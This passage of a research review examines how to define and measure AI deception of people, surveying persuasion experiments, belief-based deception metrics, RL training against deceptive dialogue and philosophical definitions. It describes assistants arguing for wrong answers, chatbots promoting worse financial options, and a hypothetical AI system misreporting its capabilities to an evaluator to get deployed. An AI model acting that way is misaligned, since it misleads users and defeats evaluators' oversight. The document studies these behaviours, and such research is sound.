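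Participants chose the answer Claude argued for 89% of the time when that answer was right and 46% of the time when it was wrong. For human persuaders, who earned money for succeeding, the figures were 85% and 35%. Participants answered wrongly 11% of the time when Claude argued for the right answer, and about 34 percentage points more often when it argued for the wrong one.

In a quiz like this, the responsiveness condition always holds for someone who wants the reward, because she would choose differently if she knew the other answer was right. The test therefore counts her as believing whichever answer she gives, even if she is guessing. Her answer is also a report of what she thinks, so the data can't show whether people who believe a false claim act on it.

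Jones and colleagues tested whether people stop trusting an assistant that keeps misleading them. Students answered 30 questions, mostly about physics and probability, and then discussed five of them with an assistant based on the language model GPT-4.5. On the first four, the assistant argued for the right answer every time (helpful), half of the time (mixed) or never (unhelpful). On the fifth, it always argued against the student's own answer. In the first two experiments, the student had been unsure about the fifth question, and the assistant was right about half of the time. In the third, the student had been very confident and right, so the assistant was always wrong. Some students in the third experiment saw only a one-line hint naming an answer, with no argument. The table gives the share who adopted the assistant's answer on the fifth question.

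| Experiment | Students told the right answers after each question? | Helpful | Mixed | Unhelpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: conversation | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: conversation | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: conversation | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: conversation | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3: hint | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3: hint | No | 19% | – | 16% |

Without feedback, students followed the assistant equally often whether it had been right four times or wrong four times. Yet in the second experiment they had some idea of the difference, rating how often the assistant was wrong at 3.0 for the helpful one and 4.0 for the unhelpful one on a scale from 1 to 7. An observer who inferred their opinion of the assistant from how often they followed it would have missed this difference.

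Even with feedback, students did not distinguish deception from honest error. In the first experiment, they rated it about as likely that the unhelpful assistant had made honest mistakes (5.7 out of 7) as that someone had told it to mislead them (5.9).

Some students who adopt the assistant's answer may just be guessing again. To allow for this, Jones and colleagues assume that a student whose confidence in the first answer is c, on a scale from 0 to 1, would switch by chance with probability (1 − c)/2. On the fifth question of the first experiment, this probability averaged 40%, so chance switching could account for much of the unhelpful assistant's 61%.

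They also measured how far students' confidence moved towards the assistant's answer, which can lead to different conclusions from looking only at whether they switched answers. They counted confidence in the assistant's answer as positive and confidence in the other as negative, and halved the change. If the assistant's answer is B, a student who goes from 20% confident in A to 20% confident in B has moved 20 points and switched, while one who falls from 95% to 5% confident in A has moved 45 points without switching. Under the two-part test, only the first student counts as having changed belief.

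The published averages suggest how common the second kind of change was. On the fifth question of the third experiment, average confidence was 95% beforehand and 81% afterwards, 29% of students switched, and confidence moved 29 points towards the assistant's answer. If s is the average final confidence of those who kept their answer and t that of those who switched, then

0.71s + 0.29t = 81 and (95 − 0.71s + 0.29t) / 2 = 29,

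which gives s ≈ 83 and t ≈ 76. If both groups started out equally confident, those who kept their answer lost only about 12 points of confidence and account for roughly a seventh of the total movement. So the answers capture most of the change in belief in this experiment, although an average of 83% could conceal a few students who were close to switching. The same calculation for the first experiment gives those who switched a final confidence of about 77%, which is hard to reconcile with mere guessing.

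Other experiments measure belief without any separate decision. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), participants described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then talked to a model randomly assigned to argue for or against it. The main outcome was the change in belief. A second conversation corrected any false claims. Participants did not have to do anything that depended on the conspiracy being real, so the two-part test cannot be applied.

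*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which people tried to discover a rule while talking to a chatbot. The default responses of a popular chatbot, which tends to agree with its users, made people more confident but brought them no closer to the truth. If someone keeps the same wrong rule and only becomes surer of it, a test that reads beliefs off decisions detects no change.

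### Medical scenarios

Members of the public who consult a language model about symptoms can fail to take in true claims, as well as adopting false ones as people often did in the quizzes. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 UK adults written medical scenarios and asked what they would do if the same thing happened at home, on a five-point scale from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Participants also listed the medical conditions behind their choice. Three groups used a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used their usual methods, mostly an internet search or their own knowledge.

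Given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course in fewer than 44.2%. The control group named a relevant condition more often than the people using the models and chose the right course about as often.

Part of the loss occurred because users left out some relevant symptoms, as they did in the first message of 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely. But the models still mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations. At least 47% of the users who saw a relevant condition in the chat did not put one on their list, based on the lowest of those figures and the highest share of users who listed one. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation,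 only a third of them correct, and users were barely better than chance at picking out the right ones.

These models are now old, and newer ones may generate better questions. The study is still useful here because it recorded a list of conditions, which is close to a record of belief, alongside a course of action. But the action was hypothetical, and a course of action is a poor guide to which condition a person suspects. Someone who would call an ambulance might suspect a stroke, a heart attack or a bleed on the brain.

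Staying at home is no more informative. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed on the brain in similar words, and a model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Suppose the second participant stays at home. She would have called an ambulance if she had known it was a bleed, and would presumably have stayed at home if she had known it was not. The test therefore implies that she falsely believes it is not a bleed, although she may never have considered one. Her list would at least show what she did consider. The researchers did not randomise the models' errors, so their results do not show how many participants a false statement misled.

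### Personal advice

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 UK residents talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their own health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the first group said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group.

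Well over half of the control group, who chatted with the chatbot about hobbies, later said they had followed its advice. Many of them may have been describing things they would have done anyway, so the headline rate is a poor measure of the advice's effect. These reports also depend on memory and on what people are willing to tell researchers. Giving the chatbot access to personal information raised the rate from 73.6% to 77.7%, and this difference is easier to interpret because the researchers assigned access at random.

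The study recorded what people reported doing, but not whether they believed any particular claim, so anyone applying the two-part test has to supply the claim. Suppose a chatbot tells a man that an evening walk will help him sleep, and he goes for one. Under the test, he believes that the walk will help. But a walk takes little effort, so he may go even if he thinks it is unlikely to help, just as the homeowner buys insurance while thinking a fire is unlikely.

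If that reasoning is right, people should follow high-stakes advice less often. Luettgau and colleagues found no such difference. They scored advice by how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming it was, and people reported following more than 60% of even the highest-stakes advice. This is some evidence that people don't follow advice merely because they have little to lose. But the researchers did not assign the stakes at random, and a chatbot may recommend leaving a job mainly to people who were already about to leave.

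The study also can't show who was misled, because a filter replaced any potentially harmful advice before participants saw it. Other research suggests that people pay attention to the reasons they are given. According to *Tailored to you* (2026), Landes and colleagues varied how well an AI system justified its moral advice and found that people seldom adopted badly justified advice.

### Petitions and donations

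Two large projects recorded real actions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 UK adults to talk to an AI model for about seven minutes. The model tried to persuade them to sign a real petition on a subject such as nuclear disarmament or animal welfare, while a control group discussed something neutral. To sign, people had to enter a name and email address on a separate website. The researchers also asked people how strongly they supported the petition.

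The conversations increased petition signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. They also increased support for the petitions, but the versions of the AI that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight persuasion strategies in the second, and neither differed significantly from zero. Supplying information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes and the worst for getting signatures.

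These correlations compare group averages, so they don't show that a person's attitude is unrelated to whether they sign. In the second experiment, the effects on signing also ranged only from 16.2 to 23.7 points, which makes a correlation hard to detect. A more informative analysis found that attitudes changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing increased mostly among people who already did.

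This pattern is a problem for the two-part test. Suppose Nadia has long believed that a new law would reduce cruelty to animals, but she never signs petitions. Knowing that it would reduce cruelty would not make her sign a petition for it, so by the test she has no belief about it. The AI then persuades her that signing takes only a minute and is worth the effort. She signs, and would not have done so if she had known that the law would not reduce cruelty. By the test, she now has the belief, as though the conversation had produced it, but the conversation changed only her willingness to act.

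The second project, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), includes four experiments. Three measured agreement with policy positions. In the fourth, people talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a professional fundraiser, then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and talking to a fundraiser raised it by 6.6 pence.

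The AI was instructed to give concrete facts about what donations achieve, but what people gave doesn't show whether they believed those facts. Someone who keeps the whole pound may believe every word and still want the money. One donor may give because she believes the money will help, and another because refusing would feel mean after a pleasant conversation. The first would have kept her money if she had known the facts were false, but the second would still have given. The experiment recorded what people gave but not what they would have given had they known.

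The researchers checked the accuracy of the claims made in the policy conversations. The share of false claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether listeners thought their partner had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally strongly associated with changes in attitude. Listeners evidently failed to notice many false claims, but this does not show that they believed them. Some may have taken in only a general impression that the case was strong.

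The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, they detected no effect on a new decision to donate. A modeller who infers beliefs from a later decision may therefore miss a belief that the person once held but has since lost.

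### A paid choice between two funds

In Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, a false recommendation leads directly to a worse choice. Each investor decided how much of an income of 100 units to put into an index fund in each of six periods, then chose between two providers of the same fund. Provider A took 2 units from each payment and 9% of the final value. Provider B took 6 units from each payment and 3% of the final value. An investor who puts in x units per period therefore does better with A if

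0.91(x − 2) > 0.97(x − 6),

which is true when x is below 66.7. Above that, B is better. The fund's performance multiplies both sides equally, so the better provider is the same whether the market rises or falls, and attitudes to risk make no difference.

A random draw determined which provider a chatbot would promote. Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better provider. The share rose to 87.2% when the chatbot promoted the better one and fell to 34.4% when it promoted the worse one. Telling investors that the chatbot came from a bank with a financial interest in their choice made no significant difference.

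The two-part test suits this case unusually well because there is little doubt about the two decisions that nobody observes. Investors who want more money would choose A if they knew A was better and B if they knew B was better. By the test, 65.6% of the investors to whom the chatbot promoted the worse provider falsely believed that provider was better, compared with 36.3% of those who had no advice. The chatbot therefore misled at least 29 of every 100 investors to whom it promoted the worse provider, and many of the others who chose that provider would probably have done so without the chatbot.

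Some of these beliefs may only be guesses. If every investor without advice either worked out the right answer or guessed, and half of the guesses were wrong, then about 73% guessed.

The stakes were also tiny. Given the fund's expected performance, choosing the worse provider cost an investor who put in all 100 units about 6 pence on average, and no investor more than about 9 pence. Someone with so little to lose might follow a chatbot to save effort, without forming much of an opinion. Greubel and colleagues asked investors afterwards how confident they were that they had chosen the better provider. Their answers measure belief, but making a choice may itself have raised their confidence.

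### How many misled people the test would miss

In the quizzes, the test detects almost everyone who ends up favouring the false answer, because giving that answer is the decision. It misses people who believe something false but have no decision that depends on it, like the curious train user, and people who decide against their false belief. None of these studies counted either group.

A rough calculation shows how many misled people the test could miss. If a share r of misled people face a decision that depends on the false claim, and a share k of those act in line with their belief, the test detects only the fraction r × k. In the laboratory games, people usually acted in line with their stated beliefs between half and three quarters of the time, so this calculation uses 0.7 for k. Jones and colleagues found that a consistently unhelpful assistant led 48% of confident students to abandon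 a correct answer when they got no feedback. If 48 of 100 users were similarly misled and all 48 faced a relevant decision, the test would detect about 34 and miss 14. If only half of them did, it would detect about 17 and miss 31.

The value of r is a guess and must vary greatly between uses. It is probably high for advice about which fund to buy and low for questions about history. The value of k comes from games between strangers and may be too low, since some of the inconsistency in those games arises because players report their beliefs unreliably.

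### An experiment that would separate belief from action

To settle the matter, researchers would need to randomise whether a message is true, measure belief and action separately, and vary the stakes. The choice between two funds could be adapted as follows:

1. A chatbot claims that fund A is better. The claim is true for a random half of the participants.
2. Other participants learn from the experimenter which fund is better. Their choices show what people do when they know the truth.
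3. A random half of those advised by the chatbot state their credence in its claim before choosing, for a small reward under a scoring rule. The rest only choose, which shows whether the question affects the choice.
4. Everyone is paid according to their choice, and the experimenter varies the cost of each kind of mistake.

As in the war game, the rewards determine how high a participant's credence must be before she should choose A. If a wrong choice earns nothing and a false message leaves her credence that A is better at 0.6, her best choices are:

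| Reward for choosing A correctly | Reward for choosing B correctly | Threshold for choosing A | Best choice | Two-part test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £1 | £1 | 0.5 | A | Believes the false claim |
| £3 | £1 | 0.25 | A | Believes the false claim |
| £1 | £3 | 0.75 | B | Believes the truth |

If participants' choices change in this way across these schemes while their stated credences stay the same, the test's results depend on the stakes as well as the belief. If nearly everyone with a credence above one half chooses A under all three, the test's results match stated belief, and the objection about stakes matters less in practice than in theory. A fourth scheme, which pays the same whatever people choose, would reproduce the situation of the user with the suitcases. In that group, the test cannot detect that participants who state a high credence in the false claim have been misled.

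The experiment is feasible. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 60%, at the usual 5% significance level, requires about 385 people per group. Two versions of the message, three payment schemes with and without the question about belief, the fourth scheme with the question, and groups who know the truth under the first three schemes make 20 groups, or about 7,700 people. The petition experiments had nearly twice as many. Ethics would limit the experiment to modest sums and to false claims that the experimenter corrects afterwards, so it could not show how people respond to a false diagnosis.

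Existing studies each have some of these features:

| Study | Truth of the message randomised | Belief | Action | What the two-part test could conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Yes | Confidence in the answer | Paid quiz answer | Which answer a person favours |
| Jones and colleagues | Yes | Confidence before and after | Quiz answer | Whether a person's favoured answer changed |
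| Bean and colleagues | No | Conditions listed | Hypothetical course of action | Little about which condition a person suspects |
| Luettgau and colleagues | No | Not for specific claims | Reported, weeks later | Little without knowing what people would have done anyway |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, petitions | No | Attitudes | Real signatures | May mistake new willingness to act for a new belief |
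| Hackenburg and colleagues, donations | No | Attitudes and ratings of the partner | Real donations | Little without knowing why people gave |
| Greubel and colleagues | Yes, through the provider promoted | Confidence after choosing | Paid choice | Which provider a person favours, including by guesswork |

None of these studies randomly varied the stakes. The study by Greubel and colleagues comes closest to the design needed, since it combines a randomised recommendation with a paid choice and a control group without advice. It would also need to measure investors' credence in the chatbot's claim before they choose, and vary what a wrong choice costs them.

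## Definitions and measures that represent the listener's belief directly

A definition of deception can include T's belief as a separate quantity instead of inferring it from T's decision. Such a definition can cover people who come to believe something false but don't act on it, like the curious train user, and it can distinguish a slight shift in credence from complete conviction. But applying it requires working out what T believed before the conversation and how T responds to what it hears.

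### A listener who trusts most statements

*Defining Deception in Decision Making* (Abdulhai, Caroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a seller, Sam, who tells a buyer, Luca, about some features of a house. Luca has a prior belief about the house and an assumption about how Sam chooses what to say, which determines how much each statement changes Luca's belief. Luca then decides whether to sign up for a showing by choosing the action with the highest expected reward.

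They measure deception by regret, which is how much worse Luca does after listening to Sam than by acting on the prior belief. Sam is deceptive if regret is positive, altruistic if it is negative and neutral if it is zero. (The printed formula subtracts the two rewards in the opposite order, which would swap deceptive and altruistic.) The reward can be either the outcome Luca cares about or the accuracy of Luca's beliefs, so regret gives two measures of deception.

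In a study with 50 people, the belief version agreed better with human ratings of deceptiveness than the outcome version did. The belief version's correlation with the ratings was 0.67 for conversations about a house, 0.25 for nutrition advice and 0.37 for small talk between colleagues, compared with 0.34, 0.17 and 0.26 for the outcome version. A regression that combined the two had higher correlations (0.70, 0.37 and 0.48, in the same order), although some of that gain may come from fitting the combination to the ratings. Like the two-part test, the outcome version misses lies that don't change what Luca does, because regret is then zero.

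Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, apply the idea to longer conversations. (RL is reinforcement learning, or training by reward.) They describe the world as a list of facts, each either true (1) or false (0). S can assert each fact, deny it or leave it out. T is naive and assumes that anything S states is correct with probability 1 − ε, where ε is small. If T's credence in a fact is b and S asserts it, T's new credence is

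b′ = b(1 − ε) / [b(1 − ε) + (1 − b)ε].

With a prior of one half, the new credence is 1 − ε. If S leaves the fact out, T's credence stays the same.

Let v be the list of true values, bₜ the list of T's credences after S's message number t, and n the number of messages. The vertical bars mean adding up the absolute differences across all the facts. The two measures that use T's beliefs are:

deceptive regret = (|b₁ − b₀| + |b₂ − b₁| + … + |bₙ − bₙ₋₁|) / n

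belief misalignment = (|v − bₙ| − |v − b₀|) / n

Deceptive regret is the average amount by which a message changes T's beliefs, in any direction. It is different from the regret in the 2024 paper. Belief misalignment is the average amount by which a message moves T's beliefs away from the truth, and it is negative if they end up closer to the truth.

Suppose a house is small, has a garage and stands in a noisy street. The buyer starts with a credence of 0.5 in each of "it is big", "it has a garage" and "it is quiet", so her total distance from the truth is 1.5. With ε at 0.1, three sellers who each make two statements have these effects:

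| Seller's statements | Buyer's credences (big, garage, quiet) | Distance from the truth | Deceptive regret | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not big (true), has a garage (true) | 0.1, 0.9, 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| Big (false), has a garage (true) | 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Big (false), quiet (false) | 0.9, 0.5, 0.9 | 2.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Deceptive regret is the same for the honest seller and the one who lies twice. Belief misalignment separates them, but the seller who lies once scores zero on it because the truth about the garage cancels the lie about the size. If the buyer cares only about size, this seller has misled her about the one thing that matters to her. The 2024 paper leaves open the similar question of whether S deceives T if T's beliefs get slightly worse overall but better on the points relevant to T's decision.

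Dividing by the number of messages also means that irrelevant remarks lower the score. A seller who says only that the house is big scores 0.4. If the seller adds nine remarks about the weather, the score falls to 0.04, although the buyer is just as wrong about the house.

The model also treats the facts as unconnected. In an example from Abdulhai and colleagues, a seller truthfully says that a house has many bathrooms, and the buyer wrongly infers that it has many bedrooms. A lie can also improve the buyer's estimate. If a small house has many bedrooms, a seller who claims it is big can lead the buyer to correctly expect many bedrooms. The researchers left such connections out of their experiment because human raters would have struggled to judge these cases reliably.

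### Agreement with human ratings

For the 2025 experiment, pairs of language models held conversations in four settings. A seller tried to get a buyer to a house showing, a nutritionist advised a patient, a charity worker asked for a donation, and two negotiators divided up books, hats and balls. Twenty people then rated 60 of the conversations, 15 from each setting, on a scale from 1 (least deceptive) to 5 (most deceptive). The researchers compared these ratings with five automatic measures:

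| Measure | What it records | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Belief misalignment | How far T's beliefs move from the truth | 0.788 |
| Deceptive regret | How much T's beliefs change | 0.738 |
| Deception count | Share of messages that a language model judges deceptive | 0.672 |
| Falsehood count | Share of messages that a language model judges false | 0.609 |
| Deception rating | A language model's average rating of the messages | 0.584 |

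Both measures that use T's beliefs did better than the three that use only S's messages. The gap between the two belief-based measures is small for a sample of this size. If the highest correlation was computed from 60 conversations, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.67 to 0.87.

The result for deceptive regret is surprising, because that measure doesn't distinguish an honest seller from a liar. It may have done well because most of the large changes in these conversations were for the worse, or because raters regard anyone who has a lot of influence as somewhat deceptive. If the second explanation is right, part of the correlation for belief misalignment may also reflect influence.

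The researchers then trained a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to play the seller, with a penalty for belief misalignment. Its misalignment score was 0.11, compared with 0.42 for the untrained model and 0.49 for the developer's instruction-tuned version. Its task reward was also lower than the instruction-tuned version's, at 0.40 against 0.53, so honesty apparently made it less persuasive. Telling models to be truthful worked less reliably, with one scoring 0.33 on misalignment and another 0.75.

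Abdulhai and colleagues describe the change from 0.49 to 0.11 as a 77.6% reduction in deception. But they had rescaled the scores to lie between 0 and 1, so zero on this scale doesn't mean that S left T's beliefs alone. Raw scores in the housing task generally ran from −1 to 0.5. If the rescaling is linear over that range, a conversation that leaves T exactly as well informed as before scores 0.67, and an average of 0.49 means that buyers usually ended up closer to the truth. The trained model would then have become more informative, which is still an improvement, but the percentage has no clear meaning. (It is like saying that 20 °C is twice as warm as 10 °C.)

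The researchers also evaluated the trained model with the same measure they had used to train it. A lower score could mean that the seller had become more honest, or that it had learned what the measuring model responds to. To find out which, people would have to read the new conversations or, better, take part in them.

### Where the beliefs come from

None of these conversations had a human listener. The researchers asked a language model what the listener thought after each message and treated its answers as the listener's beliefs. The human raters judged the conversations as onlookers. The correlations therefore show that the measure predicts whether an onlooker will call a conversation deceptive, but not that it tracks what a listener would believe.

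The paper's worked examples give some reason for doubt. In one, protein, hydration, exercise and giving up carbohydrates all boost energy, and herbal tea does not. The patient starts with correct beliefs about all five and wants only to eat more protein. After a first message that deals only with protein, the model's list of what the patient believes in contains only protein. The list of what the patient wants is identical, so the model may have recorded the patient's wants as beliefs.

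The researchers give this conversation as an example of subtle deception because of a hedged and misleading sentence about carbohydrates. That sentence changes nothing in the recorded beliefs, because the patient had stopped believing in giving up carbohydrates three messages earlier. The other half of the score comes from exercise. The nutritionist calls exercise one of the most effective ways to gain energy, and the patient agrees that it has benefits but doesn't want to do it. The final record lists the patient as not believing in exercise.

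In another example, a charity worker leaves out unflattering facts, and the researchers attribute the high score to the donor's resulting belief that the charity has already helped 100 children. But the model records this belief before the worker speaks, so it can't have raised the score. The score rises because, by the end, the model records the donor as believing that the charity has high administrative costs, which is false in this example, and as no longer believing that it plans a community kitchen, which the worker has discussed throughout.

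These are only two conversations, and such errors may average out over thousands. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that the measure can go wrong if a listener misunderstands S or resists changing their mind, but say this doesn't affect their setup because their listener is rational. The listener in these two examples doesn't look rational. Every belief in the published examples is either 0 or 1, so in practice the measure loses the gradations the formula allows.

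Using absolute distances also causes the problem that affected the scoring scheme without squares. In the war game, T's credence that S is strong is correctly 0.9. Suppose that T naively treats S's decision to defend as a statement that S is strong, with ε at 0.1. T's credence rises to 0.81/0.82, or about 0.988, even though S always defends and T has learned nothing. Because S is strong in nine games out of ten, T's average distance from the truth falls from 0.18 to 0.11, so S counts as having informed T. The average squared distance rises from 0.090 to 0.098, as it should, because T is now overconfident. A model trained to reduce belief misalignment might therefore learn to overstate whatever is usually true, and squaring the distances would remove that incentive.

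Researchers who study people can apply the same idea using real listeners' reports instead of a stand-in. Jones and colleagues had an assistant argue against students' correct answers, and the students' reported confidence moved 29 points towards the wrong answer from before the conversation to after it. If confidence translates into credence as those researchers assume, this shift is the belief misalignment for a single fact, before dividing by the number of messages.

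### A separate model of the game for each agent

The naive listener has beliefs about houses but hardly any about S. People who take advice often have views about what the adviser knows and wants, and those views affect how much of the advice they believe. The incomplete-information influence diagrams of Foxabbott and colleagues represent such views explicitly.

In this framework, a modeller writes down a collection of subjective models, one of which is the true model. Each contains an influence diagram and, for every agent whose beliefs matter, a probability distribution over the collection. Agents always know their own beliefs, but they can give the true model a probability of zero. Because each model contains beliefs about models, a small collection can represent what S thinks T thinks S thinks, and so on indefinitely.

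The example of the AI system under evaluation needs only two models. The system has high capabilities with probability 0.1. It gains 1 if the evaluator deploys it and loses 1 otherwise. The evaluator gets 0 if it does not deploy the system.

| | True model | System's model |
|---|---|---|
| What the evaluator observes | Capabilities and report | Report only |
| Evaluator's payoff for deploying the system | 1 if the report is honest, −5 if not | 1 if capabilities are low, −5 if high |
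| Which model the evaluator believes | True model | System's model |
| Which model the system believes | System's model | System's model |

The system expects to earn 0.8 on average by being honest, because it believes the evaluator would reject it whenever its capabilities were high. It expects to earn 1 by always reporting low capabilities. In fact, the evaluator deploys only honest systems, so honesty would earn 1 and always reporting low capabilities earns 0.8.

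Game theorists usually assume that all agents derive their beliefs from a common prior by learning different facts. That is impossible here because the system assigns the true model zero probability in both models. A common prior would have to do the same, but the evaluator is certain that this model is true.

A Nash equilibrium is not a reliable prediction in such a game either. The evaluator is certain that the system's model is wrong, so an equilibrium can have the evaluator choosing at random in that model, even though the system believes it is the true one. Foxabbott and colleagues instead limit the depth of the beliefs and work up from the lowest level. Suppose the system thinks that the evaluator expects an honest report. The system then predicts that it will be deployed if it reports low capabilities, so it always reports them as low. The evaluator anticipates this, checks the capabilities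 and rejects the system if they are high.

A highly capable system thus tries to deceive the evaluator and fails, because the evaluator's belief about its capabilities is true. The system itself has a false belief about what the evaluator can see. An ordinary causal game can't express that belief as a proposition unless the modeller adds a variable for what the evaluator observes. Foxabbott and colleagues don't define deception, but their framework represents the beliefs a definition would need.

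They take those beliefs as given, which is reasonable for an invented system. For a real person, someone has to find out what they are. Consider the user whom the assistant sends to a taxi with a false report of a cancelled train. To model her in this way, one would need to know:

- her credence, before the message, that the train was cancelled;
- her credence that the assistant earns a commission;
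- how often she thinks it would lie if it did;
- what she thinks the assistant knows about her plans.

An experimenter could ask about each of these beliefs under a scoring rule, or reveal the commission to a random half of users and compare the changes in their beliefs. The answers aren't always clear. In the study by Jones and colleagues, students rated honest mistakes and deliberate misdirection as almost equally likely explanations for an assistant's errors. The listener's decision is even less informative, because she might take the taxi if she thinks the assistant has no reason to lie, or if she knows about the commission but thinks the company would punish a lie. Asking also gets harder at each level, since her view of the train is one number, while her view of what the assistant thinks about her is a distribution over many possible opinions.

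Representing the listener's belief directly is especially useful when the listener stops acting on that belief. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection*, study agents that model one another's thinking to different depths. A deeper-thinking agent can manipulate a shallower one, which can't work out what its opponent is doing. They give the shallower agent an alarm that goes off when the opponent's behaviour doesn't fit any opponent it can model. The agent then switches to what they call an out-of-belief policy. For example, it quits the game, accepting a lower payoff so that manipulation also lowers the opponent's payoff.

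One of their games is a repeated ultimatum game, in which a sender proposes how to split some money and both players get nothing if the receiver refuses. Suppose the receiver would refuse a low offer if it knew a better one was coming, and accept it if it knew no better one was coming. If the alarm makes the receiver refuse, the two-part test implies that the receiver expects a better offer, when in fact it has stopped relying on its expectations. A model with separate beliefs and actions can represent this.

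### What the deceiver has to believe or want

Definitions that mention T's belief can still differ in what they require of S. In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, Christian Tarsney (2024) argues that society should hold AI systems to stricter standards than people. He offers a definition that doesn't mention S's mind. A statement is deceptive if it tends to lead its audience away from the beliefs they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, where they have all the relevant information available and enough time to think about it.

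This standard and distance from the truth can give different results. Suppose a car has a fault that no available inspection could reveal, and a seller passes on a clean inspection report. The buyer's credence that the car is sound rises, so belief misalignment is positive. But she would also believe the car was sound if she had all the available evidence, so the statement isn't deceptive by Tarsney's definition.

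Dung's (2025) definition adds a condition about S's goals. An entity is capable of deception if it can cause false beliefs, or prevent true ones, through behaviour that occurs because that effect serves its goals. For Dung, an entity has goals if attributing them helps to explain or predict what it does, even if it has no internal representation of a goal.

Thormann, in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes* (work in progress, 2026), thinks that such definitions count too many errors as deception. In one of his examples, Mary's phone shows the wrong date, so she thinks it is Tuesday when it is Monday. John makes fun of her, so she shows him the phone to make him stop, and he believes her. Mary has made an honest mistake, but the definitions by Tarsney and Dung would both count it as deception if applied to people, because she has given John a false belief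 and her wish not to be mocked explains why.

The same can happen with a language model that has learned from internet forums that a seahorse emoji exists. If a user doubts this and the model links to a forum post, the model spreads an error that its internal states represent as true. Thormann notes that Tarsney defines deceptive statements and Dung defines a minimal capability, so neither set out to define the strategic deception Thormann has in mind.

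His own definition is close to the traditional one, with simpler states in place of beliefs and desires. A generalized belief and a generalized desire are states whose function is to jointly cause behaviour that tends to bring about what the system desires if its belief is true. They must also be separable, meaning that changing either one while keeping the other fixed must change the behaviour. A thermostat with an adjustable target qualifies because its reading and target can vary independently, but an animal's alarm call that always triggers the same response does not.

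S strategically deceives T about a proposition p if:

1. S's behaviour causes T to believe p, which is false, or keeps T from believing that p is false;
2. S believes that p is false;
3. S behaves this way because it desires T to have the false belief, or to lack the true one, and believes that the behaviour will have this effect.

Thormann uses "believes" and "desires" in the generalized sense here, but allows ordinary belief when T is human. Unlike Ward and colleagues, he requires S to aim at T's belief rather than T's decision, so an assistant can deceive a user who never acts on the false information.

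The table applies these definitions to four versions of the train example, all with the train running. The entries for Thormann's definition are based on the assumption that the assistant can have generalized beliefs and desires, and that when it lies, it knows the train is running and wants users to believe it isn't.

| Case | Ward and colleagues | Belief misalignment | Tarsney | Dung | Thormann |
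|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant lies, and the user takes a taxi | Deception | Positive | Deceptive | Deception | Deception |
| The assistant lies to a user who is only curious | No deception | Positive | Deceptive | Deception, if it lies because such beliefs usually pay | Deception |
| The assistant repeats an error from the railway's data feed | No deception | Positive | Deceptive, if correct information was available | Deception, if it reports because being believed serves its goals | No deception |
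| The assistant offers a discount on taxis and says nothing about the train | Deception | Zero | Not deceptive | No deception | No deception |

Only Thormann's definition agrees with ordinary judgement in all four cases, but it requires more information about S. If the assistant ran a fixed script that announced a cancellation to everyone, it would not believe that the train was running, so the second condition would fail. The definition by Ward and colleagues requires only that the assistant not believe the train is cancelled, so it would still count the scripted lie as deception if the other conditions held.

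Tarsney considers leaving out S's mind an advantage for risk assessment, because a system that can persuade people to buy a harmful product or vote for an authoritarian is dangerous whatever goes on inside it. Thormann agrees but argues that a system with the states he describes can adapt its deception to each listener, so his definition better identifies systems that are likely to succeed.

To apply it, researchers would have to find those states. Classifiers trained on a language model's internal activity can often identify whether a statement is true and what a character in a story believes. Thormann argues that nobody has yet shown that language models represent the effects of their own answers on a listener's beliefs and choose answers because of those effects. He suggests looking for such a representation at the end of a deceptive answer, then disrupting it to see whether the model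 becomes worse at deceiving. This would be evidence only about S. As stated, all three definitions require T to have a belief and leave open how to establish that when T is a person.

### Logics of deception

Logicians have represented beliefs explicitly for decades by using an operator for "believes". Researchers such as Chiaki Sakama have used logics of this kind to analyse lying and deception. If B_T φ stands for "T believes φ", then a false belief is

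B_T φ ∧ ¬φ,

and "S believes that T believes φ" is B_S B_T φ. The notation separates three conditions that the two-part test tends to merge. T can believe φ, believe that φ is false, or believe neither. Someone who never hears about the earthquake because S hid the newspaper is in the third condition, so a logic of this kind can treat Chisholm and Feehan's negative deception as different from planting a falsehood.

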